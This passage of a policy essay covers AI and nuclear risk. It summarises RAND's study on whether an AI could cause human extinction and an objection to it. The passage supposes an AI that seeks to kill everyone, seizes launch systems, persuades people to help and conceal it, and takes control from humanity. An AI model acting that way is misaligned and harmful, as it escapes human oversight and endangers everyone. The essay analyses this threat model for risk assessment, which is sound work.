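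Better information would calm a crisis most if both sides had it and it showed that neither was preparing to attack. But a satellite network that reassures one country by tracking its enemy's mobile missiles gives the enemy a reason to fear losing them. So whether AI calms or inflames a crisis depends partly on what it reveals and to whom.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is reassuring about a more extreme outcome, human extinction. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American why they expect some people would survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads are too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all usable farmland, and burning the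 most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The researchers assumed the AI intended to kill everyone and did not estimate how likely it was to try. They concluded that it would need to aim at extinction, control physical systems such as launch equipment, persuade people to help it and hide it, and keep working after society collapsed. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control from humanity would not need to hurry and could choose its methods later. This is a fair objection to judging the risk one weapon at a time, but it assumes the AI has already taken control.

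None of this much affects whether AI could help start a nuclear war. In the routes through fear, haste and deception, people make the final decision, and the AI needs no hostile aim and no control over a weapon. A war that RAND's researchers would not count as extinction could still kill far more than 100 million people, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold for a catastrophe. Vermeer himself calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic" and recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, which would limit the damage from a war whether or not AI helped start it.
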